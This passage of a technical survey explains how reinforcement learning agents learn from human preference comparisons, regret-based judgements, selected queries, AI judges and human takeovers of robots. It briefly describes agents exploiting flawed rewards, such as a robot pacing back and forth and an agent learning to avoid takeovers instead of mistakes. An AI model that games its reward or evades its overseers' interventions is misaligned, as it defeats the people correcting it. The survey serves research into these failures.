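Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how likely each is to win.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3 for a clip of the table-clearing robot lowering a plate into the tub, and to 1 for a clip of it dropping the plate in. The formula gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2) = 0.88 that a person prefers the first clip. But people sometimes press the wrong key however clear the choice is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The probability then becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84.

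Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(first preferred) + μ₂ log P(second preferred)],

where the sum runs over all the answered pairs. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose the second, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5. Without the allowance for random answers, the plate example adds 0.13 to the loss if the person prefers the gentle robot and 2.13 if not. The allowance matters most when the model is confident. If the two sums differ by 10, a single slip of the finger would add 10 to the loss, and the model would bend its other predictions to reduce it. With the allowance, no answer can add more than about 3.

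Each answer raises the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip by the same amount and lowers it for every step in the other. Credit assignment therefore depends on many answers. Over hundreds of pairs, gentle placements appear mostly in chosen clips, while irrelevant details appear about equally in chosen and rejected clips.

Under the formula, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted choices when the clips are equally long, because the constant cancels out of R₁ − R₂. A reward of −1 per step until the table is clear therefore predicts the same choices as a reward of +1 per step, but a robot trained on the second would never finish. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that this weakness partly explains why researchers so often force tasks to a fixed length. Christiano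 and colleagues instead did so because ending an episode when the robot falls over gives away part of the goal.

### Results on robots and games

The researchers tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then answered questions for between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The researchers also tried a simulated trainer that always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward.

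On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, for which human answers worked better. The people comparing clips had instructions to prefer those in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help.

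The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward existed, judging the comparisons themselves. Besides the backflip and driving level with other cars in Enduro, both described earlier, they taught a simulated robot to run on one leg using 800 comparisons.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. With human feedback, 5,500 answers per game often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. On Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, the agent trained by people beat the one trained on the true reward, which rarely passed a car by chance and so had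 little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each human result comes from a single run, so the differences between games may partly be luck.

The group also tested the feedback format and the clip length. When the simulated trainer gave each clip's total reward instead of a comparison, the robots learned much less well, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither format was consistently better. The model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so the researchers chose the shortest length that avoided this.

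### Feedback during training and beforehand

In another test, the simulated trainer gave all its answers at the start of training instead of throughout. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the change in the agent's own behaviour. Wrong answers cannot explain it, because the simulated trainer never made a mistake. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls, so early clips probably teach the reward model that missing is bad but very little about winning a point. As the agent improves, it reaches long rallies that no early clip contained, and the model can only guess their reward. If the trainer continues to compare new clips, these rallies appear in them, and the trainer can prefer a winning shot to another return. This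 remedy depends on the trainer seeing what is wrong, and a later section deals with agents that only look successful.

### Summed reward or regret

The formula treats people as if they added up the rewards inside each clip and ignored everything before and after. The Enduro contractors didn't do this. They rewarded an agent for closing in on a car it had not yet passed, even though their written instructions said, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

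Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If V\* and Q\* are values under the best policy, the regret of one step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), and a clip's regret is the sum over its steps. The probability of preferring the first clip is then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁)).

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step until the table is clear, and it starts each clip 10 steps from finishing. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the tub, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard formula gives a probability of 0.5 that a person prefers the first. But the robot is 8 steps from finishing at the end of the first clip and 12 at the end of the second. It wasted no steps in the first clip and 4 in the second, so the regrets are 0 and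 4, and the regret formula gives a probability of 0.98.

To find out which formula fits people's choices better, the researchers taught participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game about a delivery van on a grid, with all rewards in dollars. They kept 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret fit better than summed reward, but neither formula predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret formula typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and summed reward about 54%.

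With about 180 answers or more, both the regret and summed-reward formulas led to near-optimal driving, but with 90 or fewer, the regret formula did so more often. The researchers had also collected extra pairs specifically to help the summed-reward method. Without those pairs, it did worse than driving at random.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret always reveal which policies are best, while answers based on summed reward may not. This failure can happen because people make no mistakes. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, but a person who judges clips by their reward ranks winning above the safe action, and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. If the person sometimes chose wrongly, the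 frequency of the errors would show how large the differences in reward were. A person who judges by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it lost.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when the standard method is applied to answers based on regret. The method can still work, and simple arithmetic explains part of the reason. A reward model fitted to such answers will tend to predict 0 for the best action and a negative number for any other, so an agent that maximises the sum still picks the best actions. The undetermined constant can change which actions maximise the sum. In the tub example, a step towards the tub scores 0 and a step away scores −2. If 1.5 is added to both, a step away followed by a step back earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the robot can keep earning reward by pacing back and forth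 forever.

### When the person is wrong about the task

The regret model assumes that the person can recognise the best course of action, which is doubtful for tasks that people want an agent to do better than they can. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge of the map connects to the right edge prefers the clip in which the robot goes left. A learning algorithm that has the correct map, and assumes that the person does too, infers that there is a large reward on the left.

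They solve this by scoring a clip by its summed reward plus the person's estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner fits the rewards and this estimate separately, so the false hope about the left edge goes into the estimate and the rewards stay correct. They prove that this works if the person imagines the future consistently from one clip to the next.

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) require less of the evaluator, who only has to guess how well the agent on the screen would carry on. Their method needs no reward model, but it needs more human judgements because it shows the same pair to several evaluators. It converts the share of votes into a difference in reward, so that 88% in favour means a difference of about 2.

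*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) also uses regret, but measures it as the gap between what the best policy would achieve and what the policy that produced the clip would achieve. A clumsy robot that grasps a cup correctly but will probably drop it later therefore scores worse than a skilled robot that makes the same grasp. The training data must record which policy produced each clip.

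| Basis of choice | Score of a clip | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Rewards inside the clip | Only what the clip shows |
| Regret | Minus the shortfall of each action from the best one | The best way to do the task |
| Reward plus the person's estimate | Rewards inside the clip, plus what the person expects next | The future, but mistakes are allowed |
| Reward plus continuation | Rewards inside the clip, plus what this agent would earn next | Roughly how well this agent performs |
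| Regret with a known policy | Minus the shortfall of this agent from the best policy | The best way to do the task, and how this agent would continue |

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the last of these to written reasoning. They argue that a reader judges a half-finished solution by where it seems to be heading, and they report gains on mathematics benchmarks.

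Even so, summed reward is still the usual choice. *PrefO2O* (2026), for example, uses it. Summed reward is easier to compute than regret, which requires the value of the best policy, and that value changes with every update of the reward model. The choice between them also matters little when people compare single replies from a language model, because a reply that counts as one step has no later steps to anticipate.

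Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) returned to the delivery game and reworded the question for groups of nine. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. Teaching people to calculate either quantity worked better, but the regret training did not carry over to a new game, and the researchers suspect that it tired people out. The answers of people trained to use summed reward fitted that formula well, but agents that learned from those answers still did comparatively badly. The researchers attribute this to ambiguities in the formula, which remain even when people follow it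 faithfully.

### Judgements that depend on the whole clip

All of these scores are sums over individual steps, but some behaviour cannot be judged one step at a time. In a double backflip, the robot makes two full turns in one jump. Halfway through the second turn, it may look exactly as it did halfway through the first, so a reward model that scores each moment separately cannot distinguish one flip from two.

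*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that reads the clip up to each step before predicting that step's reward, so it can count turns. The network also reads the whole clip and gives each step a weight, because people tend to judge by striking moments. The weighted sum of the rewards replaces R in the Bradley–Terry formula. The agent trains on the predicted rewards without the weights.

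A simulated one-legged robot learned to do double backflips from 300 human answers, while a robot with a standard reward model failed. The earlier single backflip had taken 900 answers, but the two experiments differed too much for a fair comparison.

The researchers also trained agents on recorded behaviour, using their own judgements as feedback. In mazes where a four-legged robot must reach a goal, agents trained with the new model scored 49 on average, against 20 with a standard reward model and 59 with the task's true reward. On robot-arm tasks, the new and standard models were nearly level, at 75 and 73. A different network with memory but no weights scored only 24 in the mazes, so memory alone did not explain the improvement. The weights were highest at moments a person would notice, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or tipped over.

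A simulated trainer that added up the true reward often disagreed with the human judges, for example because it ignored which way the robot was facing. The standard model did better with this trainer than with people on some easy tasks, so tests with simulated trainers can overstate how well it learns from people. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs instead of using such simulated answers about clips.

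### Risk and disagreement between people

Behavioural research has found that people also give rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers this bias for robots that move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. In preliminary tests with simulated users who had the bias, a learner that allowed for it recovered much better rewards than one that assumed users weighted outcomes by their actual probability. The tests do not show how real pedestrians would answer.

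Finally, the formula has only one set of rewards, while the answers usually come from several people. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want the robot to clear the table quickly and 40 want it to be quiet. The model fits a difference of log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of speed, the same as if all 100 were undecided but leaned slightly towards speed. An agent that maximises this reward is quick every time, so the 40 never get the quiet robot they wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons implicitly applies a rule for combining people's wishes that nobody has openly chosen.

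Majorities can even have circular preferences, such as quick over quiet, quiet over thorough, and thorough over quick, which no single score can reproduce. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) therefore uses pairwise preferences directly and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival.

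## Getting more learning out of each human answer

A comparison takes a person only a few seconds, but training may need thousands of them. Researchers try to reduce this work by choosing questions whose answers will improve the reward model more, or by getting more training out of the answers they already have.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, each on a different random sample of the human answers. For every candidate pair of clips, each model predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first. The researchers then asked people to compare the pairs on which these predictions varied most.

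Suppose one clip shows the table-clearing robot carrying a stack of plates, and the other shows it carrying plates one at a time. If three models give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that a person prefers the stack, the question is worth asking because either answer will be strong evidence against one of the models. If all three give 0.5, the clips may be hard to tell apart, and a person's answer would be nearly random. But all three may also give 0.5 for a pair that anyone could judge at once, if they learned from the same answers and none of those answers compared stacks with single plates.

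The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so a program that considers only the uncertainty of the average would rate the two pairs equally. *PEBBLE* (2021) compares this rule, called entropy sampling, with disagreement and random choice.

Expected information measures how much an answer should narrow down which model is right. The uncertainty of a prediction p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

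which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The expected information is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. For the plates, this is

H(0.5) − [H(0.1) + H(0.5) + H(0.9)] ÷ 3 = 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.35 bits.

For three models that all give 0.5, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

Disagreement and expected information can rank questions differently. Three models' predictions of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 are exactly as spread out as predictions of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.31, but the expected information is 0.04 bits for the first set and 0.10 for the second. In the second set, one model gives an answer a probability of only 0.01, so getting that answer would nearly rule the model out. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) calls disagreement only a crude approximation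 of the information a question would yield.

### Questions that change what the agent does

Disagreement-based selection made performance worse on some of the 2017 tasks. One reason it can choose questions poorly, according to *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is that the reward models may disagree about behaviour that doesn't matter. For example, the robot's reward models might disagree strongly about whether dropping a cup is worse than dropping a plate. The program would then ask a person, even though a good robot drops neither and the answer won't change what it should do.

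OPRIDE therefore compares values instead of rewards. It trains two reward models and derives a value function from each, V₁ and V₂. From a store of recorded behaviour, it picks the clips A and B with the largest

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

Suppose V₁ gives clip A a value of 8 and clip B a value of 3, while V₂ gives them 4 and 6. V₁ minus V₂ is 4 for A and −3 for B, so the result is |4 − (−3)| = 7, and the human's answer will support one function over the other. If V₂ gave them 6 and 1, the result would be 0. The functions would still assign different values to each clip, but both would rate A 5 points above B, so a comparison could not separate them.

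Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks, with a simulated trainer that answered ten questions per task. On the seven tasks where they compared rules for selecting questions, agents scored 83 on average with OPRIDE's rule, 57 with a rule based on disagreement between reward models, and 58 with random questions. More questions helped at first, then made little difference. On a hammering task, the score was 50 after ten questions, 79 after thirty and 80 after a hundred.

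They also recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each answered 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in every game. In Breakout it scored 257, and the next best method scored 154. This trial is weaker evidence for the selection rule because the evaluators answered questions that OPRIDE had chosen, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how the rival methods got their answers. Part of OPRIDE's lead could also come from its heavier discounting of later rewards where its value estimates differ.

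Cercola and colleagues tried active selection on a small language model, with another AI model giving all the answers instead of people. Their program pairs a reply that its reward model rates highly with either another strong reply or the one whose chances of beating the first are least certain. After 1,400 answers, the reward model correctly predicted about 59% of unseen choices with strong pairings, 60% with uncertain pairings and 56% with random ones. In a single longer run with 3,500 answers, it predicted 63.5% with strong pairings, 58.7% with uncertain pairings and 54.9% with random ones. Once the model had learned the basics, comparing good replies with each other seems to have helped more than choosing uncertain pairings.

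When a task is easy, asking for help at random times can work as well as choosing when to ask. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) had a simulated robot arm ask for help only when its progress stalled or reversed. It always picked up a cube, and it used 13.2% of its question budget, compared with 26.6% for an arm that asked at every opportunity. An arm that asked at random times also succeeded every time, while using 12.6% of its budget. The researchers point out that the task was simple enough for help to be useful at almost any moment.

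### Designing the question for the person who answers

A program can also create new behaviour to ask about. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, assume that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of features such as its length and how much of it crosses grass. The program keeps a set of plausible weights and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after every answer. To form a question, it does the following:

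1. It draws several very different sets of weights from those that are still plausible.
2. For each set, it works out the best route if those weights were the person's true preferences.
3. It calculates the expected information for every pair of these routes and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats this in altered surroundings, for example with different road surfaces, and shows the person the most informative pair it has found.

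Altering the surroundings matters because some settings give no information about a user's preference. If the shortest route is paved all the way, a delivery robot takes it whether its user dislikes grass or doesn't care. If the program turns one stretch into grass, the two kinds of user want different routes. Suppose both kinds are equally likely at first, and a user who dislikes grass would choose the grass route with probability 0.1, while one who doesn't care would choose it with probability 0.9. If the user chooses the grass route, the odds that they don't mind grass rise to 9 to 1.

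In the user study, 25 people compared routes for a robot arm moving over a cluttered table and for a delivery robot. Each person tried three methods, the proposed one and two alternatives, and answered six questions per task. One alternative showed random routes in randomly altered surroundings, and the other showed routes based on the program's current best guess about the weights. To compare the learned rewards with known weights, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping away from electronics or asphalt.

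| Median result | CRED | Random routes | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the assigned preferences, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the assigned preferences, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload, lower is better | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its accuracy advantage over random routes on the table task. With simulated users, random routes had done about as well as CRED on the delivery task. Those routes didn't have to reach the customer, so they varied more and in principle revealed more. But people found them harder to interpret, a difficulty simulated users don't have. The study doesn't show how well CRED would learn people's own preferences, which may be less clear than an instruction.

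*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has already seen demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the coffee away from the laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. An earlier method by the same group can detect this neglect in the demonstrations. The new program keeps what the robot learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about people, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about distance from people, so choosing questions by expected information leads to questions about that distance. The program can also display the uncertain feature and prompt the person to concentrate on it.

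Twelve participants answered questions under four conditions: with neither addition, with only the corrected starting point, with only the explanation, and with both. In each condition, they answered ten questions on each of two tasks. Both additions significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. In all four conditions, the researchers gave the program the correct diagnosis of what the demonstrations had neglected, which it would not always have in practice.

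Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. One person was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. Their reservations match a problem in the simulations: when only one feature was in doubt, explanations helped at first, but results declined as questions continued. The program assumes that a person who has read the explanation ignores every feature except the one it names. It therefore learns nothing from the answers about how far the robot should stay from people if that means moving closer to the laptop.

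Labelling a single clip can provide more information than comparing two. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) wanted agents to learn a repertoire of behaviours, such as walking, running and backflips. Their trainer names the behaviour in a clip or marks it as irrelevant. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest divide evenly among four behaviours. A label then identifies a relevant behaviour half the time. A comparison helps teach a given behaviour only if one clip shows it and the other doesn't, which by their formula has a probability of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 11%. With sixteen behaviours, that falls to 3%, while labels stay at 50%.

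When people label clips, the choice of clips still matters. When the program chose clips at random, only 2% of the labels for a simulated one-legged robot were for a relevant behaviour. Choosing clips by their predicted category raised the share above 50%.

### Using an answer more than once

An agent often stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each stored step includes the reward that the reward model predicted, which becomes outdated as new answers change the model. Suppose the model first predicts 0.8 for dropping a plate into the tub, and forty answers later it predicts −0.5. If the stored drops kept their old reward, the agent would continue to learn from them that dropping plates is good. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the rewards of all stored steps whenever the reward model changes, so each new answer also corrects what the agent learns from old experience. In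 a test with 1,400 questions on a four-legged walking robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly.

PEBBLE also has the agent explore unsupervised before anyone answers a question. An untrained agent's random movements rarely give people anything useful to compare, but after this exploration, even the first clips show varied behaviour. Exploring first improved both the speed of learning and the final result.

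*SURF* (2022) gets extra training data from pairs of clips that nobody has judged. If the confidence of the reward model's prediction for a pair exceeds a threshold, the program uses that prediction as a *pseudo-label* in place of a person's answer. With a threshold of 0.95, a pair with a prediction of 0.97 would join the training data, while a pair at 0.70 would not. SURF also varies the answered pairs by cropping the clips. A 60-step clip contains 11 different 50-step stretches, so two such clips can yield 121 pairs that share a single human answer.

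Neither technique adds new information about what the person wants. Pseudo-labels extend the model's judgements to similar clips, and if the model is confidently wrong, they reinforce its mistake. Cropping assumes that the person's judgement of a clip holds for every stretch of it, which is wrong if the robot smashes a plate in the last five steps and the crop removes them. Hussonnois and colleagues used both techniques and saw little improvement.

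*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tries to replace the human trainer with a separate network that imitates the trainer's ratings. The trainer first rates the agent continuously by moving the mouse up and down a scale. The program shifts the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for the trainer's delay, then adds them to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, the separate network learns to predict the trainer's rating from the situation and the action. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes.

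Fifty adults with no previous knowledge of the system trained agents on bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek. In the two maze games, success rates were up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm and no trainer. In bowling, the methods performed almost equally well. The researchers checked the imitation only by inspecting its ratings on a few new runs. They didn't test agents that continued for the second ten minutes without any ratings, so the benefit of the imitation is unclear.

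The imitation may also become outdated. Like TAMER, it assumes that a trainer's approval depends only on the situation and the action, which the virtual-dog experiment contradicts. A trainer who stayed might have stopped praising a half-right search of the maze by the fifteenth minute, while an imitation that was no longer updated after ten minutes would keep praising it.

### How far to trust simulated trainers

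Most of the results above come at least partly from programs that answer instead of people, according to a known reward. Hussonnois and colleagues measured how well such a program matched people in a navigation task, where an agent moves around a circular room and should learn to reach four target areas. They labelled 400 paths themselves in about 20 minutes, and 30% of their labels differed from the program's.

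They think the main cause was that the simulated trainer rejected paths that ended just outside a target, while people often accepted them. Random variation also contributed, because the simulated trainer doesn't always give the same label to the same path. If a path meets the criterion to a degree of 0.7, it gets the target's label 70% of the time and "irrelevant" otherwise, so two passes over that path would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Some of the 30% would therefore remain even if people shared the simulated trainer's standards exactly.

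The agents trained by people and those trained by the program ended up with similar skills, so the disagreement did little harm here. However, the task was simple, and the human labellers had designed the experiment. In separate tests on simulated walking robots, making 10% of the labels wrong had only a small effect, while making more than 50% wrong significantly reduced performance before fine-tuning.

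The kind of error matters as well as the number. Random slips tend to cancel out over many answers, but if a trainer always accepts near misses, the reward model will learn to reward them too. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated trainers whose mistakes depended on features of the behaviour, and found that these mistakes can be harder to detect than random ones with an algorithm designed to filter out random errors. A method that works despite random errors in simulation may therefore fail with people whose mistakes follow a pattern.

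### AI models that answer instead of people

A simulated trainer needs a reward function, which people lack when training an agent for a new task, but an AI model that understands images and text needs only a description of the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses such a model to compare clips and pick the better one or mark no preference. A reward model then trains on these answers with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

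Since the answers contain mistakes, the same paper considers using the *mean absolute error*, which penalizes them less. Suppose the reward model gives a probability of 0.99 that the first clip is better, and the AI model wrongly picks the second. The standard loss is −log 0.01 = 4.6, but the mean absolute error is only 0.99, so a few wrong answers have less influence on training. This helps with scattered mistakes, but it cannot correct for an AI model that consistently misunderstands the task.

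*PEARL* (2026) measured how reliable a model's judgements were in another field, AI tutoring. Two experienced teachers independently compared 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues, then resolved their disagreements. A reward model trained for this task agreed with them on 82.0% of the pairs. It agreed on 94.3% of the pairs with a clear difference but only 69.3% of the close pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The teachers may also have found some of the close pairs difficult.

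This limits how much human work an AI substitute can save. Clear pairs are easy to delegate to an AI model, but a partly trained reward model often predicts them correctly already. Selecting pairs by disagreement or expected information favors those the reward model cannot yet judge. If those pairs are also close calls for people, the AI model is least reliable on the pairs where its answers would help most.

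*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) instead divides the labeling between a vision-language model and a more reliable source, called an oracle. The vision-language model scores how well an image matches the task description, and the program uses these scores to label most pairs cheaply. It sends selected pairs to the oracle and uses the answers to train the reward model and improve the vision-language model. If the oracle is a person, each answer therefore also improves the vision-language model's later labels.

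People still have to write the task description, judge the difficult pairs, and check a sample of the AI model's answers, as the teachers did. They also have to supply whatever the description leaves out. For example, a model may have learned that robots should not break plates, but a picture of the table does not show whether a particular household wants its leftovers kept.

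## Learning when a person takes over the controls

A robot that learns by imitating demonstrations often recovers badly from its own mistakes. Suppose the table-clearing robot closes its gripper slightly too far to the left and tips a cup over. The people who demonstrated the task rarely tipped cups, so the training data contain almost no examples of what to do next. The robot is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it learned from. Roboticists call this *compounding error*. According to Amin and colleagues, it is why imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time, but hardly ever one that succeeds every time.

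Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. If each mistake spoils only one step, an average run has one bad step. If the robot never recovers from its first mistake, an average run has about 37. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average to 2 when mistakes spoil one step, but roughly triples it to 114 when the robot never recovers.

Further flawless demonstrations don't help much, because none of them start from a tipped cup. In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the robot gathers the missing data by running its current policy, mistakes included, while an expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation that comes up. The program then adds these answers to the demonstrations, retrains the policy and repeats the process. But people find it hard to specify the right movement for a robot arm without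 performing it. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the trainer watches the robot and takes the controls when it performs badly, and the program adds the trainer's actions during the takeover to the training data. These corrections start where the policy goes wrong, which may be why a hundred corrected runs helped so much more than a hundred further demonstrations in Ai and colleagues' comparison.

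### Copying, penalising and storing takeovers

HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the trainer's corrections. If the trainer sets a tipped cup upright, the robot learns to do the same and also copies any clumsy movements the trainer made.

RLIF (2023) instead learns from when the person takes over. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how RLIF turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward and then applies reinforcement learning. The trainer has to step in at the right moments but doesn't have to steer well. However, the agent may learn to avoid takeovers rather than mistakes, a problem that a later section examines.

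HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, stores the trainer's actions during a takeover as experience. The robot learns from those actions and its own by the same standard, whether they lead to success. If it finds a quicker way to set the cup upright, it can drop the trainer's way.

A takeover can also count as a comparison between two actions. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the trainer's action together with the one the robot was about to take, and moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. The strength of this push depends on how much better the critic currently rates the trainer's action. By the same formula as for comparisons of clips, a lead of 2 points gives a target weight of 0.88, and if the robot's latest choice is rated 2 points better, the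 weight is 0.12. In one task, the robot was supposed to press a bell from above. A robot trained without the comparisons tended to rush to touch the bell and slide sideways near it.

| Use of the takeover | Method | What the robot learns from the tipped cup | What the trainer must do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the correction | HG-DAgger | To right the cup as the trainer did | Steer |
| Penalise its start | RLIF | That the steps just before the takeover were bad | Step in at the right time |
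| Store it as experience | HIL-SERL | Whether righting the cup this way leads to success | Show at least one way to succeed |
| Compare two actions | OHP-RL | To prefer the trainer's movement to its own | Choose better than the robot at that moment |

### HIL-SERL and its uneven record

Training with HIL-SERL goes as follows:

1. The trainer steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A program learns to tell them apart from camera images. It then gives a reward when the task is complete and 0 at every other step.
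2. The trainer gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into one store of data.
3. The robot practises, and the trainer takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. The robot's own steps go into a second store, and the trainer's steps go into both.
4. Each update of the policy and the critic draws half its data from each store.

The last two steps give corrections extra influence. If the first store holds 5,000 steps and the second 50,000, a correction appears in training eleven times as often as a step the robot chose itself.

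The HIL-SERL robots learned twelve tasks, including plugging a memory card into a computer, fitting a car dashboard with two arms, and assembling a shelf. They succeeded in all 100 test runs of every task. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for a timing belt task that took 6 hours. Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. For ten of the tasks, these policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using a similar number of runs and takeovers. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6, because discounting makes an early reward worth more, while a policy trained by imitation copies the speed of the person who taught it.

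Luo and colleagues repeated three of the tasks without takeovers, giving the robot 200 demonstrations to compensate. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Takeovers seem to have mattered most for precise work that needs constant adjustment. Another task was whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, which happened too fast for anyone to intervene. The robot learned it from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

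Other groups have had less success with HIL-SERL. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, PACT, on five tasks with a different robot arm. HIL-SERL succeeded 85% of the time at pressing down a toaster's handle. On the hardest task, lifting a part off one peg and fitting it onto another, HIL-SERL reached 10% after 143 minutes, while PACT reached 62.5% after 122 minutes. Over all five tasks, HIL-SERL averaged 58% and PACT averaged 82.5%. On five other tasks, Lin and colleagues measured 84% for HIL-SERL.

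Each of these groups was testing its own rival method, with different robots, trainers and training times from the original work. Their results suggest that near-perfect success depends on the setup and the people running it as well as on the algorithm, but they don't show that the original figures were wrong.

### Credit for a mistake that somebody else repaired

Liu and colleagues attribute part of HIL-SERL's weakness to credit assignment. With the earlier reward of 1 for a cup in the tub and discount factor of 0.9, a clean grasp is worth 0.81. If a clumsy grasp tips the cup over and the trainer takes three steps to pick it up, carry it and drop it in, the recorded run still ends in success. The clumsy grasp then appears to be worth 0.9³ = 0.73, nearly as much as the clean one, although the robot might have earned nothing without the trainer.

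Luo and colleagues had warned of a similar problem. They advise trainers to avoid repeated long takeovers that end in success, because the critic then overestimates the value of situations, especially early in training. In their experience, short, specific corrections worked better.

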